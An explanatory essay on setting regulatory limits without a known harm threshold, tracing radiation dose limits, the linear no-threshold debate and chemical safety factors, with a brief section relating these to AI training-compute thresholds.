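# Regulatory limits set without a known harm threshold: chemicals, radiation and climate, and their lessons for AI compute ceilings

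## What a harm threshold is and why limits are set without one

Governments control many hazards by setting a maximum, such as the amount of a pesticide in a person's daily food, a worker's radiation dose in a year, or the number of degrees of global warming. A limit would naturally be set just below the level at which harm begins, but often nobody knows that level, and for some hazards it may not exist. Regulators still have to choose a number because inspectors and courts need one to compare measurements with.

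Radiation specialists faced the problem of setting a limit without a known harm threshold in the 1920s, food toxicologists in the 1950s and climate economists in the 1970s. Each group developed its own way of choosing a limit and then had to decide what to do when the evidence changed. Since 2023, the same problem has arisen in proposals to cap the computation used to train an AI model.

### Dose, response and threshold

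A dose is the amount of something harmful that a body takes in. For a chemical, toxicologists usually give it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For radiation, physicists measure the energy that tissue absorbs, in grays (Gy). They then weight it for the type of radiation and the sensitivity of the organ to get sieverts (Sv). The dose-response relationship describes how the size or probability of harm changes with the dose. If harm is zero up to some dose and rises above it, that dose is the harm threshold.

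Toxicologists often trace the idea of a harm threshold to the Renaissance physician Paracelsus, who taught that everything is poison and only the dose makes a thing harmless. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013), the field takes this to mean that every chemical except carcinogens has a dose below which it does no damage. The maxim only loosely supports that reading, since a risk that shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero would fit it almost as well.

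The modern definition is loose in a similar way. *Guidance on the assessment of the biological relevance of data* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017), written for the European Food Safety Authority, quotes the World Health Organization (WHO) definition of a threshold as a dose "below which a stated effect is not observed or expected to occur". "Not observed" is a much weaker claim than "does not occur". Under this definition, one chemical can also have many thresholds, because they vary by effect, by person, and over time in the same person.

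Radiation shows most clearly why some harms have a threshold and others may not. A skin burn appears only when the dose is high enough to kill or disable a critical number of cells in the tissue, and higher doses make the injury worse. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most national radiation rules follow, expects no injuries of this kind below 100 mGy (*Effects of Exposure*). Acute radiation syndrome, the sickness that follows a very large dose, starts at about 1 Sv, according to WHO's *Ionizing radiation and health effects* (2023). Acute chemical poisoning usually follows the same pattern.

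Cancer, by contrast, can begin with a mutation in a cell that survives, so a larger dose makes the disease more likely but not more severe. ICRP estimates that an extra 200 mSv raises a person's chance of dying of cancer from about 25% to about 26%. The evidence is less clear below 100 mSv, where ICRP assumes for purposes of protection that the added risk is proportional to the dose (the linear no-threshold model).

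### Three reasons for not knowing

A regulator can lack a harm threshold because one exists but nobody has found it, because there is none, or because damage rises steadily and any cut-off is a judgement about how much is too much. The remedies differ, because more research may help find an undiscovered threshold but cannot settle how much damage to accept.

Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues (2012), in *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions*, put the threshold radiation dose for cataracts at about 0.5 Gy, ten times lower than earlier studies had suggested. The earlier studies had mostly followed people for too short a time, had few subjects with low doses, and used methods too insensitive to detect early changes. The confidence intervals of the newer estimates include zero, so the data do not rule out that cataracts have no threshold. Stewart and colleagues also define a threshold "for practical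 purposes" as the dose at which 1% of people develop the injury, so some people could be harmed even below 0.5 Gy.

Most regulators treat radiation-induced cancer as having no threshold. *Health effects of ionising radiation*, a page by the Australian regulator ARPANSA, gives two reasons for assuming that risk stays proportional to dose down to zero: nobody has demonstrated a threshold, and health standards should be cautious. Only the first reason concerns evidence, and it is weak, because studies have not firmly established an effect below a few tens of millisieverts either.

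Climate policy has mostly dealt with damage that grows continuously as the world warms. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, report that very hot days become about six times as frequent in a world 1°C warmer and more than twenty times as frequent at 2°C. The frequency rises steeply, but it doesn't jump suddenly at 2°C. The paper found that no scientific assessment had justified 2°C as a safe level, and it describes the figure as a compromise between what governments considered desirable and what they considered possible. The climate probably does contain some thresholds, such as the warming beyond which the Greenland ice sheet would disintegrate, but scientists know more about the effects of crossing them than about where they are.

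Chemicals are harder to classify. Toxicologists have mostly assumed that a threshold exists and has to be found, except for carcinogens that damage DNA directly. *Regulation of chemicals demands assessment of risks rather than identification of hazards* (2026) claims a consensus that most, perhaps all, harmful effects have thresholds, and says the remaining dispute is about substances that cause mutations and those that interfere with hormones. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* (2014), which deals with the hormone disruptors, is much more skeptical of the assumption. One of its objections applies to chemicals generally. Even if every person has a threshold, those thresholds differ, so as the dose falls across a large population, the number of people harmed falls gradually, and the curve for the whole population can look exactly like one with no threshold. Since regulators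 protect populations, individual thresholds may be real and still be of little use to them.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Suppose a laboratory gives a chemical to 50 animals and none of them falls ill. If the true risk to each animal is p, the chance that all n animals escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest risk that a clean result leaves open at the usual 95% confidence:

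(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For 50 animals the exact answer is 5.8% and the shortcut gives 6%. So even if none of the 50 animals falls ill, the dose could still make about one animal in seventeen ill. A chemical with a true risk of 1% would pass the same test about three times out of five.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to series of keyhole operations in which surgeons had reported no catastrophic injuries to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

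WHO guidance gives one in a million as an example of a risk that a regulator might call negligible, according to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*. To exclude any larger risk, 3/n must be one in a million, so testing one chemical at one dose would take three million animals. All of them would have to be healthy at the end, and the result would hold only for that species.

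Real experiments are harder still, because some animals and many people develop cancer without the exposure. The investigator has to distinguish a slightly raised rate from the normal one. At 100 mSv, the expected increase in cancer is about 5% of the normal rate, and detecting it takes two perfectly matched groups of 100,000 people, according to *Importance of engaging in dialogue with the population after a nuclear accident*. At 10 mSv, the increase should be a tenth as large. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, so detecting this smaller increase takes a hundred times as many people, or something like ten million in each group. Published estimates are similar in size. *Health Risk and Biological Effects of Cardiac Ionising Imaging* gives more than five million people for doses of 10 mSv or less, and *Effective dose in medicine* gives tens of millions,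 plus matched controls.

Experimenters get around this by giving a few animals very large doses, so that many fall ill, and then extending the curve downwards. But many curves fit the results. *Safe Dose?* (Schneiderman, 1974), by a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, cites a 1971 paper in which an advisory committee of the Food and Drug Administration compared the three equations then in common use. The equations gave nearly identical results over a 256-fold range of doses and diverged only at the very low doses that most people receive.

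Equations that fit the same animal data can give very different "safe" doses. Suppose 10% of animals fall ill at a dose of 1 unit and 65% at 10 units. The "one-hit" equation, which assumes that a single event in a cell can start a cancer, fits both points. So does the "probit" equation, which assumes that the logarithm of the dose needed to make an animal ill follows a bell curve. At 3 units, they predict about 14 and 16 sick animals out of 50, a difference too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. But the dose that carries a one-in-a-million risk is about 1/105,000 of a unit on the one-hit curve and 1/120 of a unit on the probit curve, almost nine hundred times higher. The data can't show which curve is right, and a curve with a true threshold might fit them just as well.

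Human data have the same weakness. Schneiderman re-examined a study of lung and other respiratory cancers among retired American asbestos workers, which had found no direct relation between dust and cancer below a certain cumulative exposure. The workers below that level had died of these cancers at 167% of the expected rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to 275%. A regulator could report no significant excess because the interval includes 100%, but it also includes nearly three times the expected rate. The result also depended on how the workers were grouped. When Schneiderman split the same workers into three smaller groups, the middle one had a rate of 258% and an interval that started at 112%, which would count as a significant excess.

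He concluded that statistics could not establish a safe dose, and put the question in what the physicist Alvin Weinberg had called trans-science: matters that people can phrase as scientific questions and that science cannot answer. He also suspected that biologists who believed in thresholds tended to design experiments that found them, and that sceptics did the reverse. (He owned up to a bias of his own, "strongly against cancer".)

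Toxicologists can also look for evidence of a threshold in how the harm comes about, rather than relying only on counts of sick animals. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* (2011) points out that as exposure falls, the changes in molecules and cells also become milder, until pathologists can find no abnormality in structure or function. For many kinds of poisoning this is good reason to believe that a threshold exists, but it helps less in determining what the threshold is. A finding of no abnormality still depends on how many animals the investigators examined and how closely they looked. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* reports that in some studies, effects as large as 25% went undetected at the highest dose with no observed harmful effect (the NOAEL). An experiment that finds no harm at a given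 dose therefore shows only that any harm was too small for that experiment to detect.

### Limit, target and trigger

The consequences of setting a number wrongly depend on its legal force. A limit is a level that nobody may lawfully exceed, such as the maximum yearly radiation dose for a worker. A target is a level to aim for. A trigger is a level at which a further duty begins, such as a report to the government or a closer inspection. A trigger that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork. A limit can forbid something harmless if it is too low, or permit the injury it was meant to prevent if it is too high.

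People often blur these concepts. Knutti and colleagues complain that it is unclear whether 2°C is a limit the world must never exceed or a long-term goal it may temporarily overshoot. A target can also be useful without marking any physical boundary. Jaeger and Jaeger (2010), in *Three Views of Two Degrees*, defend 2°C chiefly as a focal point, a number many countries can coordinate on because they all recognise it.

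### The same problem in computing

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. (FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, describes two legal uses of this figure. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about models above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. Both thresholds are triggers, which Heim argues is the proper role for such a number. A compute ceiling would instead prohibit training any model with more than a stated number of FLOP. Setting one requires deciding how much computation is too much, but nobody has located a harm threshold in FLOP or shown that there is one. More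 compute generally produces a more capable model, but Heim calls the further link to risk perhaps the most controversial part of the case for using compute. Better algorithms also let the same number of operations produce a more capable model, so a threshold, if it exists, would fall over time. Even if a hundred large models had caused no catastrophe, by the rule of three that record would still be compatible with a 3% chance of one from the next model. That calculation assumes the next model resembles the previous hundred, which a larger one may not.

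## Radiation tolerance doses and the end of the presumed safe threshold, 1925 to 1959

Doctors began using X-rays within months of their discovery in 1895, before anyone could measure them. Operators judged a tube's strength by putting a hand in the beam and noting how soon the skin turned red, and many early radiologists lost fingers. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports that some physicians blamed the injuries on static electricity or on unusually sensitive patients. It credits William Rollins, a Boston dentist, with first suggesting a "tolerance" dose. The first numerical limit, from 1902, was about 10 rad a day, which was simply the smallest amount that visibly fogged a photographic plate.

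Specialists of this period measured radiation in roentgens (the ionisation that X-rays cause in air), rads (the energy that tissue absorbs) and rems (rads weighted for biological effect). For X-rays, one of any of these units is about 10 mSv. The 1902 limit therefore allowed about 100 mSv a day, twice what the international commission allowed a worker in a year by 1958.

### One hundredth of the dose that reddens skin

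Arthur Mutscheller, a physicist, proposed a limit with some biological basis in a 1924 talk to the American Roentgen Ray Society, published the next year. His unit was the erythema dose, the amount of radiation that reddens skin, which is about 600 rad for fairly penetrating X-rays. He observed doctors and technicians who worked behind shielding, and calculated their exposure from the tube's current and voltage, the filtering of the beam, their distance from it and their hours. They received about a tenth of an erythema dose, or 60 rem, a month, and none showed any sign of injury. Mutscheller divided this by ten for safety, which gave a limit of one hundredth of an erythema dose a month, or roughly 70 rem a year. He called this a tolerance dose, meaning one that a worker could take indefinitely without harm.

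The Swedish physicist Rolf Sievert arrived at a tenth of an erythema dose a year, close to Mutscheller's 0.12. Their agreement is only limited evidence that the dose was safe, because Sievert had reasoned in much the same way. Solid cancers usually appear 25 to 40 years after exposure, so a technician who looked well in 1924 might still have died of one in the 1950s.

Committees soon turned the monthly figure into a daily one. Six roentgens a month, spread over 25 working days, is 0.24 a day, and in 1934 the international body that became the ICRP recommended 0.2. The American advisory committee chose 0.1, which it proposed in 1934 and published in 1936 (the National Academies' *History of Radiation Regulation in Medicine* gives the later date). The Americans attributed the gap mainly to a difference in method, since they measured the beam in air. Their limit stayed in force through the Second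 World War and covered workers on the Manhattan Project.

### Radium in the dial painters' bones

The limit for radium was based on deaths and injuries among workers. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories employed young women to paint watch dials with luminous radium paint. The women used their lips to shape their brushes to a point and swallowed a little radium each time. The body stores radium in bone, where it keeps irradiating the tissue for life, and many of the painters died.

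In the 1930s the physicist Robley Evans developed a way to measure the radium inside a living person, which let doctors compare each patient's injuries with the amount in her body. By 1941 an American committee had about ten years of clinical observations on 27 people. Harm seemed to occur only at 1 microgram or more, so the committee set the limit at a tenth of that, 0.1 microgram. Its members, many of whom had examined the patients themselves, then agreed that they would feel comfortable if their own children had that much radium in their bodies.

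This limit was better supported than Mutscheller's, because the committee had evidence of injury at a known amount and could tell how far below it the limit lay. But 27 people is a very small sample. By the rule of three, even if all 27 had carried the same amount and stayed healthy, the true risk at that amount could have been one in ten. The limit was nevertheless still essentially in force in the 1990s.

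Manhattan Project scientists soon adapted the radium limit for plutonium, a new element for which there were no casualties to study. In 1944 they allowed 5 micrograms in the body, the amount that would deliver radiation energy to bone at the same rate as the permitted amount of radium. The next year, after animal experiments had compared the two metals directly, the project cut the limit to 1 microgram. The Hanford plant, which made the plutonium, halved that to 0.5 micrograms, a tenth of the 1944 limit.

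### Fruit flies and the total dose

In 1927, the American geneticist Hermann Muller reported that X-rays cause heritable mutations in fruit flies. Unlike a skin burn, an inherited mutation requires only one altered gene in one egg or sperm cell. If a single hit by radiation can alter a gene, half the dose should produce half as many mutations, and even the smallest dose could cause one. Muller thought these mutations were no worse than natural ones, according to *Of Epistemes and Insects* (2026), but he worried about their long-term effect on the human population.

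At the end of the 1930s, Muller's student Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri used flies in Edinburgh to test whether the body could cope with radiation that came slowly enough, as a defender of the tolerance dose could still hope. Raman and Jha (2026) report in *Sachi Prasad Ray-Chaudhuri* that the number of mutations depended on the total dose and not on how fast the flies received it, down to a total of 400 roentgens and a rate of 0.01 roentgen a minute, at which 400 roentgens take about four weeks.

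The finding was a problem for any daily limit, because if only the total dose counts, a worker who receives a small permitted dose every day for forty years accumulates a large genetic dose, even if each day's exposure seems harmless. But the experiment was far from working conditions. Four hundred roentgens is about four times the dose at which people begin to suffer acute radiation sickness, and even the slow exposure gave the flies the whole American daily limit every ten minutes.

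Protection committees moved slowly. Wartime experiments on animals had essentially supported the 1936 limit, according to *Maximum Permissible Dose*, a US Army training text. The first large cut came in 1949, when specialists from the United States, Canada and Britain met at Chalk River in Ontario, and the basic limit for workers fell to 0.3 roentgen a week, or about 15 a year, half the old American figure. In 1954, as the National Academies recount, the American committee (by then the National Committee on Radiation Protection, or NCRP) replaced the term "tolerance dose" with "maximum permissible dose". The new term no longer implied that the body could tolerate the dose, only that someone had decided to permit it.

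### Fallout, the 1956 report and leukaemia

Until the 1950s the argument over thresholds had mostly concerned radiologists and nuclear workers. Fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests changed that by giving very small doses to almost everyone. Those doses were harmless if a threshold existed, but without one, even a tiny risk per person would mean deaths and hereditary disease across the world's population. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested the American weapons, also assessed their health risks, and it assumed that a threshold existed.

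In 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the mathematician Warren Weaver and including Muller, recommended abandoning the assumption of a safe threshold for genetic damage. In a draft press release, the National Academy of Sciences (1956) warned that radiation from any source, even medical X-rays and the natural environment, was harmful to life. The panel advised that nobody's reproductive organs should receive more than 50 roentgens by age 30, when parents have had more than half of their children.

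Human evidence seemed to point the same way. An early analysis of atomic-bomb survivors suggested that the ratio of boys to girls among their babies had shifted, as it might if radiation had damaged the parents' genes. Later analysts found that the early result was wrong, and researchers have never observed inherited radiation damage in people.

Cancer was a separate question, and most leukaemia specialists still believed there was a safe dose, perhaps around 50 roentgens. In May 1957 Edward Lewis, a fruit-fly geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, argued in *Science* that leukaemia rose in proportion to the accumulated dose in four groups of irradiated people, including bomb survivors and radiologists. He inferred that the disease starts with a mutation in an ordinary body cell. Since geneticists had found no threshold for mutations down to 25 roentgens, he thought a threshold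 for leukaemia unlikely. The chemist Linus Pauling used Lewis's figures to estimate how many people the bomb tests would kill.

Lewis's inference went well beyond his data, since nobody had definitive figures for leukaemia in people exposed to less than about 100 roentgens. Brues (1958), in *Critique of the Linear Theory of Carcinogenesis*, replied in the same journal that the human data did not show a straight line. He conceded that the data were too sparse to rule one out, but thought a threshold or a curve more likely. Because there were so few cases at low doses, each man based his preferred dose-response shape largely on his view of how cancer begins.

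### The linear no-threshold model

The idea that Muller's flies and Lewis's patients suggested has become known as the linear no-threshold model, or LNT. Its formula is

excess risk = k × D

where D is the dose and k is a coefficient that investigators estimate from people who received high doses. The ICRP's present estimate, that an extra 200 mSv raises the chance of dying of cancer by one percentage point, gives k = 0.01 / 0.2 Sv = 0.05 per sievert. A person who receives 10 mSv then has an added risk of 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

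Now suppose a million people each receive 1 mSv. The added risk per person is one in 20,000, far too small for any study to detect, but the formula predicts 50 deaths. It predicts the same number if 10,000 people receive 100 mSv each, because only the sum of everyone's doses matters. With a threshold at 100 mSv, it would predict no deaths among the million, which is why the shape of the curve mattered so much in the fallout debate.

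Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, every permitted dose carries some risk, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how much risk to accept. If there were a true threshold, a limit below it would keep workers safe.

### Five rem a year

In 1958 the ICRP cut the limit for workers to 5 rem (50 mSv) a year, a third of the previous level, mainly because of fear of genetic damage. Under the old limit of 15 rem a year, someone who started work at 18 could pass the genetics panel's 50 roentgens at 21. At 5 rem a year, the same worker would not reach that dose until 28, when more of his or her children would already have been born.

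The NCRP expressed its own limit of that year as a running total, 5 rem times the number of years since the worker turned 18. This followed the geneticists' reasoning that doses add up over a lifetime. The limit allowed a total of 235 rem by age 65. If LNT is right, a worker who received that much would add nearly 12 percentage points to his or her risk of fatal cancer, using the modern coefficient. In practice most workers received much less. The NCRP also recommended a limit of 0.5 rem a year for members of the public.

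By about 1961 specialists had concluded that they had overestimated the genetic risk. The 5-rem limit stayed because leukaemia was by then visibly more common among the bomb survivors, and cancer replaced genetic damage as the reason for the limit.

### Calabrese's case against the 1956 panel

Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, has argued since 2009 that the geneticists won this change by misconduct. He is a leading advocate of hormesis, the theory that small doses of harmful agents can be beneficial. His central charge, which Calabrese set out in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015), concerns a calculation the panel made in private. Its geneticists each estimated how many children, over the next one to ten generations, would suffer from a given exposure of their ancestors. Their answers differed enormously. Calabrese, who has read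 the panel's letters and transcripts, claims that the members kept this disagreement out of their report in *Science* because it would have weakened their case for linearity. He calls that falsification of the research record. (The US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation have funded his research on dose-response, though not, he states, that paper.)

The physicist Jan Beyea has been Calabrese's most persistent critic. In *Lessons to be learned from a contentious challenge to mainstream radiobiological science*, Beyea reports that the panel suppressed no calculations, that the evidence of the time overwhelmingly favoured a linear response for genetic damage, and that Calabrese had misread key texts and paid too little attention to statistics. He adds that the outlying studies more often showed low doses doing more damage than a straight line predicts. Calabrese had answered an earlier letter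 from Beyea at length in *LNTgate* (2016), and neither has persuaded the other.

Even on Calabrese's account, the private estimates are not evidence against linearity. The geneticists disagreed about k, the amount of harm per unit of dose. Their estimates of k could differ a thousandfold while they all still believed that harm is proportional to dose. If they concealed the spread of their estimates, they misled the public about how well they knew the size of the danger. That would be a serious fault, but it would not support a threshold.

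Calabrese has also attacked the fly experiments. In *Was Muller's 1946 Nobel Prize research for radiation-induced gene mutations peer-reviewed?*, he complains that Muller's 1927 article contained no data. He faults Ray-Chaudhuri for poor temperature control and for changing the strain of fly midway and then pooling the results. Raman and Jha respond that Ray-Chaudhuri ran the experiment eight times, printed every result, and described the difficulties. They angrily compare Calabrese's campaign to Lysenkoism, the Soviet pseudoscience from which Muller had fled. Consistent repeats are a reasonable answer to the worry about pooling, but they don't remove an error common to all eight.

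Calabrese's complaint about human evidence is harder to dismiss. Cardarelli (2024) points out that a parallel British committee reviewed the geneticist James Neel's study of bomb survivors and the American one did not. Cardarelli is a former president of the Health Physics Society, which made a documentary series out of Calabrese's history. On a UMass Amherst page, Calabrese says Muller and Weaver feared that human studies would expose the limits of extrapolating from flies and draw away research money. That motive is much harder to establish than the omission. Studies of survivors' families also could not have settled the scientific question in 1956, as the false alarm over the sex ratio shows.

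More than forty radiation scientists joined the dispute in September 2025 with *Response to Calabrese and Selby "Mistakes discovered"*. Little, Ainsbury and colleagues argue that today's model rests mainly on studies of cancer in people, with support from radiobiology and a choice to be prudent, and not at all on the 1956 genetics. They trace the model to ICRP recommendations of the 1960s, in which the commission admitted that the no-threshold assumption "may be incorrect" but saw "no practical alternative" to it and thought it unlikely to underestimate the risk.

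This is a good defence of using the linear no-threshold (LNT) model now, but it starts the history too late. *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I Genetics Panel Report to the Public* (Calabrese and Giordano, 2022) describes how President Eisenhower took radiation risk assessment away from the Atomic Energy Commission and gave it to a new Federal Radiation Council. The council, whose advisers came largely from the Genetics Panel, almost immediately adopted the panel's linear model and rejected the commission's threshold. The geneticists brought the no-threshold assumption into American policy several years before the evidence on cancer was strong enough to support it.

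## The hundredfold safety factor for chemicals, 1954 to 2026

In 1954, the year American radiation specialists dropped the term "tolerance dose", toxicologists Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a method for setting chemical limits that relies on harm thresholds. They proposed feeding a chemical to animals over a long period, finding the highest dose that did no visible harm, and allowing people a hundredth of it. Regulators still use versions of this method for most food additives and pesticides, though they later began treating many carcinogens separately.

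### Where the number came from

Dourson and Stara (1983), in *Regulatory History and Experimental Support of Uncertainty (Safety) Factors*, summarise Lehman and Fitzhugh's reasons for the hundredfold factor. People may be more sensitive than the test animals, and they differ more from one another. Some people are ill, whereas laboratory animals are healthy. The many additives and contaminants in a diet might also strengthen one another's effects. These are good reasons to use a safety factor, but none of them leads to 100 in particular. Lehman and Fitzhugh themselves called the figure "a good target but not an absolute yardstick", as quoted in *the origin of the 10⁻⁶ "one in a million" acceptable cancer risk*.

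Fitzhugh and three retired colleagues discussed the choice of 100 in the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980). Fitzhugh remembered comparing doses that were safe in animals with doses that had poisoned people. Bert Vos thought 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Geoffrey Woodard suggested that they "maybe got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it.

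Woodard also recalled a colleague's list of about 300 chemicals, which compared lethal doses in animals with some equivalent figure for people. On average, people were about ten times as sensitive as animals, and the group multiplied this by another "nice round number of 10" for safety. The four men were speaking 26 years after the proposal, and Fitzhugh admitted his memory was dull. Even if Woodard's account is right, an average gap of ten means the gap was larger for some chemicals, and for those the second ten also had to cover part of the difference between animals and people.

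Manufacturers objected that the factor was unreasonably large. John Frawley, who had trained in Lehman's division before becoming chief toxicologist at the chemical company Hercules, called it an "ignorance factor" in 1965 and said experience had shown it to be too cautious. Woodard thought that by 1980 toxicologists were treating the number as beyond question.

### From a rat to a 60 kg adult

The factor became international in June 1957, when the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives, which advises two UN agencies, met in Geneva. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the committee accepted 100 as an adequate margin "in the absence of any evidence to the contrary". It added two reasons to Lehman and Fitzhugh's: nobody knew exactly how much of an additive people ate, and a few test animals had to stand in for a very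 large population.

The result of the calculation is the acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk:

ADI = NOAEL / uncertainty factor

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which a study found no significant harm. Both it and the acceptable daily intake (ADI) are in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. "Uncertainty factor" is another term for "safety factor" that implies less assurance of safety.

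Nitrate, which manufacturers use to cure meat, is a simple example. According to *Re‐evaluation of sodium nitrate (E 251) and potassium nitrate (E 252)*, the committee started from a long-term study in which rats suffered no harm at 370 mg/kg a day:

370 / 100 = 3.7 mg/kg a day

3.7 × 60 kg = 222 mg a day for a 60 kg adult

The choice of study mattered as much as the factor. In a second rat study, even 1,820 mg/kg did no harm, and using that result would have made the ADI almost five times as high. The committee set the study aside because it had tested only for cancer.

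The committee then checked its answer another way. The body turns some nitrate into nitrite, which is more toxic, and the committee had data on how much. In people who convert an unusually large share, about 20%, the no-effect dose of nitrite corresponds to 40 mg/kg of nitrate. The committee thought a safety factor of 10 was enough because the calculation already used human data and allowed for sensitive people. Dividing by 10 gives 4 mg/kg, very close to the first answer. The agreement is reassuring about nitrate, but few chemicals have such human data.

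### Splitting the hundred

Between the 1970s and the early 1980s, toxicologists began to treat the hundredfold factor as the product of two factors of ten, one for differences between animals and people and one for differences among people. A US Environmental Protection Agency document describes a gradual change from a "nebulous fudge factor" to specific factors that scientists could in theory test. Under this split, limits based on good human studies need only the second factor.

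In 1993 the British toxicologist Andrew Renwick split each factor of ten into a factor of 4 for toxicokinetics and 2.5 for toxicodynamics. Toxicokinetics is how the body absorbs, breaks down and excretes a chemical, and toxicodynamics is how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them. The WHO's chemical safety programme adopted the scheme in 1994, but split the tenfold factor for differences between people equally, into two factors of about 3.2.

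The purpose was to let measurements replace assumptions. If experiments show that people clear a chemical half as fast as rats do, a regulator can replace the 4 with a 2, and the total falls from 100 to 50. The total can also rise if the measured difference is more than fourfold. Martin and colleagues report that clearance differs between species by as much as 38 times for drugs that the body excretes after attaching a sugar-like molecule.

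Renwick's evidence for the subdivisions was thin. For differences in how people's bodies handle chemicals, he used data on an artificial sweetener and six drugs, all tested in healthy adults. In five of the seven, the standard deviation was at most 80% of the mean. If the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80%, the 99th percentile is about 2.9 times the mean, and he rounded this up to 4 because the studies were small. For differences in how tissues react, he chose 2.5, although the data supported a larger factor. He admitted choosing values that multiplied to 100, so that the scheme "would not require a cataclysmic re-evaluation of all possible toxicants!"

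American regulators meanwhile added factors for missing evidence. The EPA calls its version of the ADI a reference dose (RfD), which it calculates as

RfD = NOAEL / (A × H × S × L × D)

A and H are the usual factors of 10 for differences between animals and humans and for differences among humans. S applies when the study was too short. L applies when even the lowest dose tested did harm, so the regulator must start from a lowest-observed-adverse-effect level (LOAEL). D applies when whole types of study, such as tests on reproduction, are missing. Each factor can be as large as 10, so the five multiplied together could reach 100,000. An EPA review in 2002 advised against using a total above 3,000, because a chemical with that many gaps in its data needs more research before anyone sets a dose for it.

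European regulators also use factors other than 100 when the evidence is incomplete. *Zeaxanthin*, a review of a yellow pigment sold as a supplement, describes how a European panel divided a NOAEL of 150 mg/kg by 200. The resulting limit of 0.75 mg/kg allows a 70 kg adult 53 mg a day. The manufacturer had asked to use only 2 mg, so doubling the factor did not restrict its proposed use.

### Testing the factors against data

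Dourson and Stara, who both worked at the EPA, made the first broad attempt to test the tens. They had little data on differences among people, so they used 490 experiments on rats in which investigators had measured how deaths rose with the dose. For each chemical, they calculated how far the dose must fall to go from killing half the animals to killing only the most sensitive 0.13%:

reduction = 10^(3 / slope)

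The slope is the number of standard deviations of sensitivity that a tenfold change in dose covers. Three standard deviations separate the average rat from the most sensitive 0.13%. At the average slope of 7.8, the dose has to fall only 2.4-fold to cover that difference, and a tenfold reduction was enough for 92% of the chemicals. For the chemical with the shallowest slope, about 1.4, the dose would have to fall about 140-fold.

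Dourson and Stara acknowledged that rats of one laboratory strain are much more alike than people are, and cited figures on children and adults that implied an 18- to 30-fold human range. Deaths after a large dose are also a poor guide to slow damage from small ones. Their result supports a factor of ten as a reasonable default, but it doesn't show that this factor protects nearly everyone.

To account for differences between species, they assumed that doses are equivalent per unit of body surface. Small animals have more surface for their weight, so the animal dose per kilogram is divided by the cube root of the ratio of human to animal body weight. That divisor is about 6 for a 0.33 kg rat and a 70 kg person, which leaves some margin within the tenfold factor. For a 30-gram mouse it is 13.3, which exceeds the factor.

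Direct comparisons varied far more. For a set of metallic poisons, people were between 2.5 and 152 times as sensitive as rats, with a typical ratio of 12. For single doses of six pesticides, the typical ratio was 11 and the highest was 100. Six comparisons of long-term doses gave a typical ratio of only 2.9. A factor of ten is therefore close to the typical ratio for short-term poisoning, and would be too small for half of those chemicals.

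The evidence supported the factors for missing evidence better. In 52 comparisons between studies of about three months and studies of two years, the harmless or harmful dose found in the longer study was usually at least half that found in the shorter one, and it was more than a tenth in 96% of cases. The lowest harmful dose was never more than ten times the highest harmless one, and rarely more than five times.

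Dourson and Stara suggested publishing a range instead of one number. For a three-month mouse study with a NOAEL of 100 mg/kg, dividing by three factors of ten gives 0.1 mg/kg, while dividing by the average corrections (2.4, 13.3 and 2) gives 1.6 mg/kg. Publishing both would show how much of the limit was caution, but an inspector would still need to know which number to enforce.

### Children and other sensitive people

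Congress doubted that the tenfold factor for differences among people covered children, and in 1996 it told the EPA to apply another factor of ten to pesticides unless reliable data showed that a smaller one was safe. Dourson and two colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2002. They found that the usual factor protected between 60% and 100% of people, depending on the study, and judged the true figure to be nearer 100% because the larger studies gave results closer to that. They saw little need for a further factor when the existing data on a chemical were good.

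Martin and colleagues agree that children are not generally more sensitive than adults, but they single out newborns, whose livers and kidneys are still developing. Several studies they reviewed suggest that the human factor, or its toxicokinetic part, is too small for about 30% of chemicals in the first two months of life, and for 70% in the first week for premature babies. An average over all children hides this difference, so the two reviews conflict less than they seem to.

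Genes can matter more than age. Some people have a slow version of an enzyme that breaks down drugs, and protecting 99% of them can require a safety factor of 26 for one such enzyme and 52 for another. People with a slow version usually don't know they have it, so they can't avoid the chemicals it breaks down slowly.

Martin and colleagues asked whether the tenfold factor for differences between people achieves a stated level of protection. No law defines "appreciable risk", so they used a standard proposed by the risk analyst Dale Hattis and his colleagues, that with 95% confidence fewer than 1 person in 100,000 should suffer even a minimal effect. Renwick and a colleague had estimated from drug data that the factor leaves 162 healthy adults per million unprotected, 16 times Hattis's standard. Hattis's own database gave about 8 people per 100,000 for a typical chemical. An estimate high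 enough to cover 95% of chemicals was 2 or 3 people per 1,000, at least 200 times the standard.

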